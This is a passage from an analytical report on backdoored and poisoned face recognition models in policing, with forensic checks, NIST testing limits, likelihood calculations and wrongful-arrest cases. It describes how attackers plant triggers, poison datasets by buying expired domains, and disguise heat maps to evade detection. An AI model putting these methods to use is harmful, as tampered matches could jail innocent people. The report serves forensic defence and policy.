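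The clean copy helps to distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial example. If a pattern also works on the clean copy, it does not depend on a backdoor. The square moved faces by only 0.1018 on the clean copy, which suggests a backdoor but does not prove one, because an adversarial example tailored to the suspect model might also have little effect on the clean copy.

The comparison also requires the examiner to know the trigger. Scamardo knew where to paste the square because he had planted the backdoor himself. His conclusion that even sophisticated manipulations leave detectable traces goes well beyond his evidence, which comes from a deliberately simple trigger that he already knew.

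### What a heat map shows

The third check, Grad-CAM, uses the network's feature maps, which are coarse grids showing where in a picture the network has found particular features. It calculates how much each grid influences the output and combines them:

$$\text{heat map}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big)$$

Here *A<sub>k</sub>* is one of the grids and *α<sub>k</sub>* is its average influence. If a square on the cheek strongly activates an influential grid, the heat map is bright over the cheek.

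The heat map from Scamardo's altered model showed a bright spot over the square, and the one from the original model did not. *Explainability Matters* (2021) reports a similar effect in backdoored models that read chest X-rays. The heat map shifted towards the breastbone, where the trigger was. A map from a middle layer located the trigger more precisely than one from the last layer.

However, an attacker can train a model to produce a misleading heat map. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a "fully disguising" attack, which changes the prediction but keeps the original heat map, and a "red-herring" attack, which changes the heat map to hide the changed prediction. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) includes examples of both on small pictures of animals and vehicles. In one set, the trigger changes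 the model's answer to "truck" while the heat map stays the same.

A normal heat map is weak evidence that a model is clean. A bright spot can also mislead, because an extractor without a backdoor may rely heavily on the area around the eyes, so its heat map could be bright over an ordinary pair of glasses. Scamardo does not report how often someone would have identified the altered model from the heat maps alone, and he treats the heat maps as support for the other measurements rather than as proof.

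### Keeping the examination itself intact

An expert also has to show that nobody changed the test results afterwards. Scamardo recorded every step of his experiments in a log protected by a hash chain. As *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, the fingerprint of each entry in such a chain includes the fingerprint of the one before:

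$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},\,e_i)$$

Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is the new entry and *H* is the hash function. Suppose an examiner logs the loading of a model, the comparison of two photographs and the resulting score as three entries. If someone later swaps a photograph in the second entry, that entry's hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes of later entries.

Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and then recalculate every hash. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System* mentions blockchains as a way to avoid depending on a single custodian. Sending the latest hash to the other side's expert at the end of each day would be simpler. Even then, the chain only protects entries once they are written. It cannot show that an entry was true, or what the police software did months before the examination began.

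### Four situations an examiner could face

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators' conclusions depend above all on what they can access. White-box access includes the weights and training data, grey-box includes the logs of the organisation that uses the model, and black-box includes only inputs and outputs. They add that investigators often have a mixture of these. For a disputed face match, the conclusions also depend heavily on whether the examiner has a clean copy of the model and knows the trigger.

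With both, an examiner can repeat the Turin experiment on the disputed photographs. Suppose the two faces matched while wearing the same unusual glasses, and the examiner obtains these invented similarity scores:

| Photographs | Clean copy | Suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Both faces with the glasses | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Glasses edited out of both | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Suppose a high match score appears only when the suspect model processes faces wearing a particular pair of glasses. The examiner can photograph many people in the same glasses to measure how strongly a match supports identity. If the suspect model matches 99% of same-person pairs and 98% of different-person pairs, the likelihood ratio for a match is 0.99/0.98, or about 1, so the match would give the court almost no information about identity. The examiner could say with some confidence that the suspect model reacts abnormally to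 the glasses and that this explains the match. Finding out who altered the model would require other evidence, such as records of who had access to the model file.

An examiner who has a clean copy but does not know the trigger can start by running the disputed photographs through both versions. If the scores differ sharply, the trigger may be in the photographs, and covering one part of the face at a time could show where it is. The examiner could also repeat the force's past searches and look for probes on which the two versions return very different candidates. A legitimate update changes some results too, so the examiner would need to know how much two clean versions usually differ. If the trigger appears in none of the available photographs, the examiner will not find it this way.

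Without a clean copy of the model, the examiner cannot show what it was like before any tampering. The general detectors from the previous section, including comparison with an independent extractor, can still help. If the photographs contain a suspicious object, the examiner can also measure the shift it causes in the suspect model alone. The shift of 1.4978 in the Turin experiment would have stood out without the original model, because it exceeds the usual distance between different people. But the printed mask pattern described earlier also affects unaltered extractors, so the examiner could show that the object makes the match unreliable, but could rarely show that somebody had tampered with the model.

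An examiner who has access only to the vendor's interface can still submit photographs and record the results. Twenty volunteers wearing the same style of glasses would provide 190 pairs of different people. If the system matched most of those pairs, but none when the volunteers took the glasses off, the examiner could tell the court that the glasses cause false matches, even without knowing why. Finding no false matches would be much weaker evidence that the system has no backdoor, especially if the examiner did not know which object to test.

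The vendor may also have updated the system since the original search. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that silent updates make results impossible to reproduce, and they note that outsiders still have no reliable way to verify a model's version. They expect findings from this kind of access to carry low confidence and to face the most difficulty in court.

### Records that must exist before the dispute

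An examiner cannot reconstruct most of the necessary evidence after a match has become controversial. The police and the vendor would have to keep the following from the start:

| Record | What an examiner can do with it |
|---|---|
| Version and settings of every network, with an archived copy and the match threshold | Repeat the search with the same software |
| Hash of each model at delivery and after each update | Find out whether the weights changed, and between which dates |
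| Training history, including datasets, suppliers and all fine-tuning | Look for poisoned photographs and see who had the opportunity to add them |
| Search log with the time, operator, software version, scores and full candidate list | Connect the match to one version and compare it with other searches |
| Original probe, and the gallery photograph as it was at the time | Test the pictures that the software actually compared |

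Examiners need the model files as well as their version numbers and hashes. A hash can confirm that an archived model is the right one, but it can't be used to recover a missing model. Examiners also need the original probe image, because a cropped or sharpened copy made for court might have lost the trigger, and a new test could then give a normal score.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose collecting the evidence that disappears fastest first, so the contents of a running system come before stored models and training records. In a police search, the scores and candidate list may be the most urgent, because the gallery changes every day and a later search could return different people. A police force that uses a vendor's software will often hold the search records but not the weights or training history. The examiner would then need both organisations to cooperate voluntarily or be compelled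 to by disclosure rules.

### Errors and attacks in other forensic tools

Investigators also use AI to sort the contents of seized phones and computers. Sanna, Regano and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics*, tested two commercial products, Magnet AI and Excire Photo AI, without access to the underlying models. They used 200 pictures to test nudity detection, another 200 to test face recognition, and three invented chats about drugs, weapons and sex.

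Magnet AI's chat analysis is designed to find grooming and sexual messages, but it flagged nothing, even in the explicit chat. Its picture analysis labelled a picture of grapes as drugs. When the researchers searched for Brad Pitt in Excire, it returned three real photographs of him and two deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI). Searches for similar faces sometimes returned people with no obvious resemblance to the chosen face. These commercial tools made strange errors even though the researchers had not added a backdoor or otherwise tampered with them, so a bizarre match alone is weak evidence of tampering.

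Researchers have planted backdoors in deepfake detectors, which an expert might use to check that a recording is genuine before comparing the faces in it. In *Where the Devil Hides*, Yuan, Dong and Li (2025) attacked eight detectors with an almost invisible trigger, a pattern that a program generates from a secret passcode and adapts to each picture. When the training data contained false labels, the trigger made the detectors call real faces fake 98.8% to 100% of the time. When the labels were correct, it made them accept fake faces as real 90.1% to 97.7% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

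Yuan and colleagues altered about 30% of the training pictures, although they give the poisoning rate as 5%. The 5% leaves out the patterns from wrong passcodes that they added to half of the real or half of the fake pictures to stop other passcodes from working. Wrong passcodes then succeeded at most 2.2% of the time in the attack with false labels and 8.5% in the attack with correct ones. An examiner who seized the program that makes the triggers but not the passcode would therefore probably see the detector behave normally.

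Four standard defences, including fine-pruning, left the attack success rate between 84% and 100%. Compressing the pictures had little effect on the trigger, but heavy blurring almost completely disabled it. A blurred surveillance recording might therefore not set off this backdoor, though the tests used faces cropped from existing datasets and resized to 512 × 512 pixels.

There is less evidence for software that turns photographs into sketches, which police can use to compare custody photographs with an artist's drawing based on a witness's description. Zhang and Ye (2023), in *Backdoor Attack against Face Sketch Synthesis*, put a 16 × 16 pixel white square in the middle of some training photographs and removed the darker strokes from the matching sketches. The trained software then left out details such as hair and beards when a photograph contained the square. Poisoning 5% of the photographs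 was not enough. Poisoning 10% to 20% usually worked, but failed on some brightly lit and grey pictures.

Zhang and Ye argue that a standard image quality score would not expose the attack, because the incomplete sketches score only slightly lower than normal ones. That is plausible for one of their two datasets, where the gap was about 4.5 percentage points. On the other, the poisoned software's incomplete sketches scored about 12 points below its normal ones, which a routine check could detect. They did not test whether the missing strokes made it harder to find the right suspect.

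## What is known about the models police use and how they are tested

An examiner can usually find out who sold a police model, because government documents in Britain and the United States name suppliers and products. Some also give the number of searches. The documents contain much less about the photographs the suppliers used for training, which is where a poisoning attack would start. The published tests measure accuracy on ordinary faces, so a model with a backdoor could do very well in them.

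### Suppliers and searches in Britain

British police mainly use face recognition software from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. The Police National Database runs version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* gives the current version as 5.9 and quotes Cognitec as saying upgrades since 5.5 have improved accuracy and reduced bias. A good test result for a newer version is therefore weak evidence about the version in the Police National Database.

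The Home Office plans to use an Idemia algorithm in a new national matching service and to offer the algorithm to police forces in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The Metropolitan Police began a trial of NEC's NeoFace in November 2026, in which 100 officers can photograph someone and search the force's custody pictures on the spot. US immigration officers also use NeoFace, in an app called Mobile Fortify, as Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices* reports. The shared name does not prove that both products grew out of the same trained network, but if they did, a backdoor in that network could affect police work in two countries.

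The number of searches varies widely between forces. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that in the year to March 2024 the Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 searches of the national database, Greater Manchester Police 5,290, Police Scotland 3,813 and South Wales Police 1,727. The national figure given earlier, 25,000 searches a month, is 300,000 a year. If a working trigger appeared in one search in 10,000, it would appear in 30 searches a year.

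### Suppliers and searches in the United States

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how seven law enforcement agencies used outside face recognition services. According to GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), six of the agencies ran about 63,000 searches between October 2019 and March 2022, or about 69 a day. The services were Clearview AI, IntelCenter, Marinus Analytics and Thorn.

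The true number is higher because the FBI could not fully account for its searches on two of the services, and the seventh agency, Customs and Border Protection, had no figures. Marinus Analytics did not track face searches, although it told GAO it could start if a client asked. Someone examining a disputed match from that service might therefore have no search log.

These services collect their gallery photographs from places such as social media and websites that republish mugshots. An all-to-one attack might be easier against such a gallery than against one made up of custody photographs. The attacker would still need a backdoor in the service's model and a picture with the trigger in the service's gallery.

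GAO's count leaves out government-owned systems, including the FBI's. In an earlier review, GAO found that the FBI had done only limited accuracy testing before it put its system into use, covering searches that returned 50 candidates but no other list length. The FBI's *Request for Information* (2025) shows that the bureau was researching the market for new face, fingerprint and iris algorithms in November 2025. A buyer has the most influence over suppliers before it signs a contract, so this would be a good time to ask for training records and an archived copy of the model.

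A list of suppliers can go out of date quickly. Biometric Update's *Biometrics benchmarks and national ID rollouts show where investment matters* reports that the IRS's criminal investigation branch bought a $63,000 subscription to Clearview AI in 2026. Less than two years earlier, the agency had told GAO that it had no plans to use an outside face recognition service.

### What the public can learn about the training data

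The National Physical Laboratory describes the photographs in its test of Cognitec's software down to the camera models and the shade of grey in the background. Its report gives no information about the photographs Cognitec trained on, so a reader cannot tell whether the company used public datasets, bought a private collection or started from a network that somebody else had trained.

Cognitec is German and Idemia is French, but their British contracts do not show which models police in continental Europe use. Berghoff and colleagues, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, consider it mandatory for developers to document how they collected and processed their data, so that someone can trace later problems. A police supplier could keep this record confidential until a court needed it, but the buyer would need a contractual right to see it.

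### Face datasets with expired web addresses

Some face datasets contain no photographs, only a list of web addresses with a person's name beside each one, so every developer has to download the photographs again. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an outsider could exploit this to replace the photographs.

Suppose a fan site hosted 40 photographs of an actor when a dataset's makers checked it in 2015. If the owner later stops paying for the domain name, an attacker can buy it and put any pictures at the 40 old addresses. A developer who then downloads the dataset will receive those pictures under the actor's name, while one who downloaded it earlier still has the originals. The attacker does not need to break into anything or know who the next developer will be.

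In 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets, three of which contained faces labelled with names. They then calculated what share of the pictures an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on domains.

| Dataset | Released | Photographs | On expired domains | Share $1,000 would buy | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
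| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |

To count downloads, researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the missing pictures. They counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those domains. Their server returned an error each time, so nobody received an altered photograph.

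For $1,000, an attacker could buy control of at least 4,400 photographs in VGG Face. In the experiments described earlier, 2,900 were enough for an all-to-one backdoor in a dataset more than twice the size. The attack is harder than this comparison suggests, because those 2,900 photographs all had the same false name and the owner of a domain cannot change any names. Photographs from a few lapsed websites may be of dozens of people. Triggers scattered across many names also produced a backdoor in those experiments, but only at a poisoning rate of 5%. An attacker could instead look for domains that hosted many photographs of one person.

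Carlini and colleagues tested whether poisoning works when the attacker does not control the labels, although not on faces. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images with captions. The model they trained on this copy mislabeled a chosen image in 60% of cases.

Developers could block the attack by checking a hash of each picture. VGG Face has no hashes. FaceScrub and PubFig do, but almost all third-party download tools for these datasets don't check them. Strict checking would also reject pictures that a website has only resized or recompressed.

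Carlini and colleagues also searched for signs that someone had already used the attack, by looking for domains that had changed hands and now returned different pictures. They found one in CC3M, a set of about three million captioned images, and none in LAION-400M. The new owner of the CC3M domain was using it to show advertisements. Neither collection is a face dataset, so the search does not show what has happened to the links in the three face datasets.

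These measurements show that an outsider had an opportunity to poison public face data. They do not show that anyone poisoned a police model, or that any police supplier trained on these datasets. A supplier that used one would be safe from this attack if it downloaded the pictures before the domains expired. There is no publicly confirmed backdoor in a police or forensic face recognition system. This is only modest reassurance, because the British and American reviews described here covered accuracy, bias, staff training and privacy, not backdoors.

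### What NIST measures

NIST runs the best-known public tests of face recognition algorithms, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. A developer can submit a new algorithm every four months. One part of the evaluation tests one-to-one comparisons, and the other tests searches of a gallery.

For one-to-one comparisons, NIST sets a false match rate and reports what share of true matches each algorithm misses at that rate. On police mugshots, with one false match allowed in 100,000 comparisons, algorithms from the four leading developers miss 0.20% of true matches and those from another twelve miss 0.21%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*.

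For gallery searches, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that only 0.3% of searches for people who are not in the gallery return a candidate. It then reports how often the algorithm misses people who are in the gallery. Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* gives results for galleries of several sizes, including one of 1.6 million people. In a gallery of that size, the 0.3% limit would allow about one false match in 530 million comparisons if every comparison carried the same independent risk.

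The results depend heavily on the kind of photograph. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* reports that in August 2026, Idemia's algorithm ranked first at matching mugshots against a gallery of mugshots, but 26th when the photo being searched showed a face from the side. A still from a shop's ceiling camera would often resemble the side-view photos more than the mugshots.

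NIST closed the search evaluation at the end of October 2026 and planned to reopen it on November 30 with pictures from more kinds of cameras, more variation in quality and longer gaps between photographs. New entrants must first pass a one-to-one test. Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* reports that they can miss at most 2.5% of matches at a false match rate of one in a million. About seven in ten of the algorithms with a published result would pass.

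A little-known developer can rank highly in face recognition tests. TrueSight Laboratories reached the top five in several search tests with its first submission, yet Biometric Update could not find a website for the company. That is no reason to suspect its model, but a buyer who relied on the rankings alone would not know where the model came from.

### Why ordinary photographs do not expose a trigger

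Suppose a model has a backdoor that matches any two people who wear one unusual style of glasses. If one test photograph in 100,000 shows those glasses, both photographs in a pair will show them about once in 10 billion comparisons. At an ordinary false match rate of one in a million, the backdoor would raise the number of false matches by about 0.01%, which is too little for any tester to notice.

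A careless attacker could choose a trigger that is too common. If one photograph in 1,000 showed the glasses, both photographs would show them in one comparison in a million, and the false match rate would nearly double. Even then, testers might conclude only that the algorithm was mediocre. NIST adjusts the threshold until each algorithm reaches the required false match rate, so the backdoor would show up as somewhat more missed matches.

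Backdoors that make two chosen people match are even harder to find this way, because the test photographs would have to include both people.

The British tests have the same limitation. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, over a range of thresholds, the algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and returned nobody in searches for people who were absent. The volunteers could wear sunglasses in some probe photographs. In the companion test of Cognitec's software, which used the same image collection, they wore no glasses in their gallery photographs. In that arrangement, a backdoor that needed sunglasses in both photographs could not have produced a false match between two volunteers.

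Yet the Cognitec test did expose a serious problem that an average would have hidden. At a threshold of 0.80, an average of 2.7% of searches returned a wrong person, but the figure was 0.04% for white people and 9.9% for Black women. The National Physical Laboratory found this because it recorded each volunteer's ethnicity and gender and compared the groups. People who wear a trigger are also a group with a high error rate, but only the attacker knows how to identify them.

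The British government plans to require police to show independent evidence that their software does not discriminate by age, gender or race. A supplier could satisfy that rule with a backdoored model. A tester could photograph volunteers in various hats and glasses and compare the photos with each other. This would catch a backdoor if one of the objects resembled the trigger, but nobody could test every possible object.

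NIST tests the algorithm that a developer submits, but police may use an older or modified version in casework.

### How a rare trigger changes the weight of a match

A forensic expert can include the possibility of a backdoor in the likelihood ratio. Suppose the evidence is simply that the software declared a match. Let *f* be the false match rate on ordinary pairs, *p* the chance that a comparison of two different people involves a working trigger, and *s* the attack success rate. The overall false match rate is then

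$$f'=(1-p)\,f+p\,s$$

The first term covers comparisons without a working trigger, and the second covers those with one. With an ordinary false match rate of one in a million, a one in 10,000 chance of a trigger and a success rate of 97%, the result is

$$0.9999\times0.000001+0.0001\times0.97\approx0.000098$$

False matches have become about 98 times as common. If the software matches nearly all pairs that show the same person, the likelihood ratio is about 1 divided by the false match rate, so it falls from about 1,000,000 to about 10,000.

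In the burglary example at the start of the report, 10,000 other people could equally well have been in the shop. Before any other evidence is considered, a ratio of 1,000,000 would make the odds 100 to 1 that the suspect is the burglar, and a ratio of 10,000 would make them about even.

The value of *p* in this calculation is an assumption, and nobody knows the real one. The table shows how much depends on it.

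| Assumed chance of a working trigger | False matches per million comparisons | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1,000,000 |
| One in 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 508,000 |
| One in 100,000 | 10.7 | 93,000 |
| One in 10,000 | 98.0 | 10,200 |
| One in 1,000 | 971 | 1,030 |

The success rate matters less. The 97% figure comes from the earlier calculation for a search without a liveness check, which used a much looser match threshold than one in a million. Even at a 50% success rate, a one in 10,000 chance of a trigger would reduce the likelihood ratio to about 20,000.

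One can think of *p* as the product of two chances. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, and one in 100 of the comparisons made with such a model involved its trigger, *p* would be one in 10,000. Both figures could easily be far too high. An expert should use the value for the case at hand. If the custody photograph shows a bare face, *p* should include only attacks that work on bare faces, such as a one-to-one backdoor or two merged identities.

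A more accurate algorithm does little to solve the problem. If the risk of a trigger, *p*, were one in 10,000, reducing the ordinary false match rate from one in a million to one in 10 million would still leave the likelihood ratio at about 10,300. At that level of risk, a supplier could rise a long way in NIST's rankings without making a match much stronger as evidence.

Forensic scientists have faced a similar problem with DNA. In *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, published in 2003, Thompson, Taroni and Aitken calculated how laboratory errors, such as mixed-up samples, weaken a reported match. Suppose the chance of a coincidental match is one in a billion, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 10,000 comparisons. The likelihood ratio is then about 10,000 instead of a billion, because an error is so much more likely than a coincidence.

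The mathematics is the same for a backdoor, but *p* is harder to estimate. A laboratory can measure its error rate by giving its staff test samples without telling them they are tests. But an attacker chooses when to use a trigger, so a thousand comparisons without an attack are a poor guide to a case where someone had a reason to cheat.

A second test can help in both cases, whether a DNA laboratory analyses a fresh sample or a face examiner uses a second supplier's extractor. Suppose the second extractor has no backdoor and wrongly matches one in 1,000 of the pairs that trigger the backdoor in the first. With *p* still at one in 10,000, triggers would cause about 0.1 false matches on both extractors per million comparisons, compared with 97 on the first alone. A match on both would have a likelihood ratio of at least about 900,000. Unless both suppliers disclose their training data, the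 examiner cannot check that they trained on different photographs.

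## Wrong matches in real cases and what courts ask of the evidence

Several innocent Americans have been jailed after a wrong face match, but none of those described here is known to have alleged a backdoor in the software. Their cases still help in judging the danger of tampering, because they show how far a case can proceed on a wrong match before someone stops it. A match caused by tampering would reach the same detectives, witnesses and judges.

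### From a fake identity card to a jail in North Dakota

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to take money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. A police investigator in West Fargo ran the photo from one of the cards through Clearview AI. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, the software returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, as a possible lead.

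Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that the search had also covered the banks' surveillance pictures. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted the mistake in March 2026. A fake card can carry anybody's photograph, so even a correct match to that photograph would not have identified the woman who used the card.

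Lipps says in her lawsuit that West Fargo's police looked at the same lead and declined to seek charges. Lucas Heck, a Fargo detective, sought a warrant. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, he appears to have relied on the match and a basic comparison with her driving licence photograph and social media accounts.

US marshals arrested Lipps on July 14, 2025, while she was babysitting. By her own account, she then spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, though for part of that time she was also held for probation violations in an unrelated matter. After North Dakota extradited her, her lawyer there obtained bank records that showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Prosecutors dropped all eight felony charges 163 days after the arrest, on December 24, but kept the right to refile them.

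Lipps lost her home and her car while she was in jail. She sued Heck and the city in September 2026. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* quotes her complaint that she "did not look like the suspect captured on surveillance video". Heck and the city deny breaking the law and that Heck presented the match as a positive identification. They say investigators used the match alongside other methods. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city concedes it had no written policy on face recognition and gave its officers no training of its own.

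### Two witnesses and an 85% match

Jalil Richardson's case involved more checks, and they also failed. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, told the sheriff's office that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met outside a supermarket. Investigators ran footage from the car park through face recognition software, which returned Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, as an "85% match".

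The buyer then picked Richardson from a photographic line-up, as did the buyer's brother, who had been at the sale and saw a line-up separately. In Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, the sheriff's office says both men had spent about 30 minutes with the seller and rejects the idea that face recognition decided the matter.

Richardson learned of the warrant when he called the police to his home about something else. He spent 33 days in jail in Charlotte and about 50 more in Jacksonville, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026, after his lawyer produced timesheets showing he was at work nearly 400 miles away on the day of the sale. By then he had lost his job and his home.

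The percentage may have made the match sound stronger than it was. The sheriff's office calls the score "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are", but such a score is not the chance that two photographs show the same person. The same office's search in Robert Dillon's case produced a 93% match, which was also wrong.

### How many cases are known

By June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Dillon, had counted at least 15 wrongful arrests since 2019, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project put the number at 16 or more, according to a Fox News report relayed in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

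Both figures are minimums, because defendants cannot complain about a search they never hear about. The ACLU's Nathan Freed Wessler says that officers sometimes deliberately leave their use of AI out of their notes. Calculating an error rate from the count would also require knowing how many arrests followed from a search.

Three more of these arrests are well documented. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) describes Dillon's arrest on a charge of trying to lure a child from a restaurant. White's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* reports that Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* covers the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who went to jail over a cheque that another man had tried to cash.

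| Person | Picture police searched with | Main support besides the match | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipps | Photograph on a fake identity card | Comparison with her other photographs | 163 days |
| Richardson | Supermarket surveillance footage | Two witnesses chose him from line-ups | More than 80 days |
| Osorio | Bank surveillance still | The detective's own comparison of the pictures | 15 days |
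| Dillon | Restaurant surveillance footage | An employee chose him from a line-up | One night |
| Woodruff | Petrol station video | The victim chose her from a line-up | 10 hours |

In three of the five cases, a witness confirmed the wrong match.

### Lookalikes, strangers and people who never appear

An ordinary false match usually resembles the offender, because the software searches for similar faces. Dillon's lawyers argue that this makes any later line-up unreliable. Police fill the other places with people who look like the suspect, not the offender. If the software has found the offender's closest lookalike among millions of photographs, that person is likely to look more like the offender than anyone else in the line-up.

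Suppose witnesses pick the real offender 60% of the time when he is in the line-up, and pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time when he looks no more like the offender than the others in the line-up do. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent. If the software has supplied an innocent lookalike whom witnesses pick 40% of the time, that ratio falls to 1.5. Two independent picks would multiply the odds of guilt by 36 in the first case and by 2.25 in the second. These invented percentages show how Richardson's two witnesses could both be honest and add very little to the evidence.

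A backdoor can make a face recognition system return somebody who looks nothing like the offender. A careful reviewer could reject that candidate, and a witness might not identify anyone. But if the attacker made the system treat two similar-looking people as the same person, the wrong match would be as persuasive as an ordinary lookalike.

Osorio's case shows that a reviewer may accept a poor likeness. According to Diario Judicial, the pictures in the court file show that he and the man at the bank were both Black with facial hair, but differed in head shape, haircut, features and skin tone. The detective still declared them a match.

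A missed match gives the reviewer nothing to reject, and it can also endanger someone else. Dillon's lawyers point out that if the offender is not in the gallery, every candidate the software returns is wrong. A backdoor that hides the offender has the same effect even when his photograph is on file. The operator sees a list of only innocent people, some of whom may closely resemble the offender.

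In Dillon's case, other evidence could have exposed the error. A restaurant employee had described the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lived about 300 miles away. Number plate records showed no trace of his car in the area. He had also told an officer by telephone that a scar ran from his hairline to his nose. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports his lawyers' allegation that the investigating officer treated the search result as a near-certain identification and left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application. A court has yet to decide whether that is true.

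### How a machine's answer affects the person checking it

An earlier verdict can influence someone who compares faces. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some volunteers first saw a label that gave an earlier verdict on the pair, either "same person" or "different people". The label moved their ratings by a full step on the scale, regardless of whether they thought the verdict came from a computer or a person.

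The volunteers could still tell the two kinds of pair apart just as well, but they changed how much similarity they required before accepting a match. Suppose a reviewer normally accepts pairs that score at least seven out of ten for similarity, and a "same person" label lowers that threshold to six. The reviewer would now accept a lookalike who scores six but still reject a stranger who scores two. If police operators react as the volunteers did, the label would do most harm with ordinary lookalikes and with attackers who choose a similar-looking victim.

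Reviewing a list of candidates is harder than comparing one pair. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015) tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system at work did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better. A police force can therefore improve its reviews by choosing and training the right people, though experience alone may not help.

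Neither experiment used matches from a backdoored model. The passport test also used official photographs, which are much clearer than most surveillance stills. A useful follow-up would mix triggered pairs with ordinary candidates and count how many of the triggered pairs the reviewers rejected.

### The Kentucky ruling and its limits

On August 30, 2024, a man in Florence, Kentucky, tried to cash a cheque with a Texas driving licence that the bank teller thought was fake. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through a face recognition system. It returned a custody photograph and a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded that the man was Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. In the sworn complaint that led to the arrest warrant, he wrote only that he had found the custody photograph using investigative tools and that the two men matched.

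Police arrested Osorio in Florida on January 9, 2025. Prosecutors dropped the case that May because he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque. Osorio then sued Kilmer. On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to end the lawsuit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

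Kilmer had claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violate a clearly established right. He argued that no earlier case had forbidden an arrest based only on face recognition. Meredith replied that any reasonable officer would know not to make such an arrest. He compared the detective to one who stops in front of each passer-by, consults a Magic 8 Ball (a toy that gives random answers) and then tells a court that he used investigative tools. The judge accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but saw little difference in principle if the officer trusts it without question.

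The department's policy counted against Kilmer. It barred officers from treating a match, without further investigation, as probable cause, the level of evidence needed for an arrest. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) includes a similar rule in its model policy for Kentucky police. The ruling came before the parties had exchanged evidence, so Meredith had to assume that Osorio's account was true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still win immunity.

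Woodruff had lost a similar lawsuit in August 2025. The judge called her arrest troubling but found that her lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause. The victim had picked Woodruff from a line-up, whereas Osorio says that nothing but the match connected him to the crime. The two decisions are compatible, but together they mean that police can satisfy the demand for corroboration with a line-up that the false match has already distorted. Under its own rules, Detroit no longer makes arrests based on line-ups that come from a face recognition search.

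Judges can weigh a match only if they know about it. Police in Cleveland, Ohio, relied on a Clearview search when they investigated a man named Tolbert for murder, but did not mention face recognition when they asked for a warrant to search his home, according to the ACLU of Ohio. The trial judge excluded the evidence they found there. On appeal, prosecutors described the match as one part of a wider investigation, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*.

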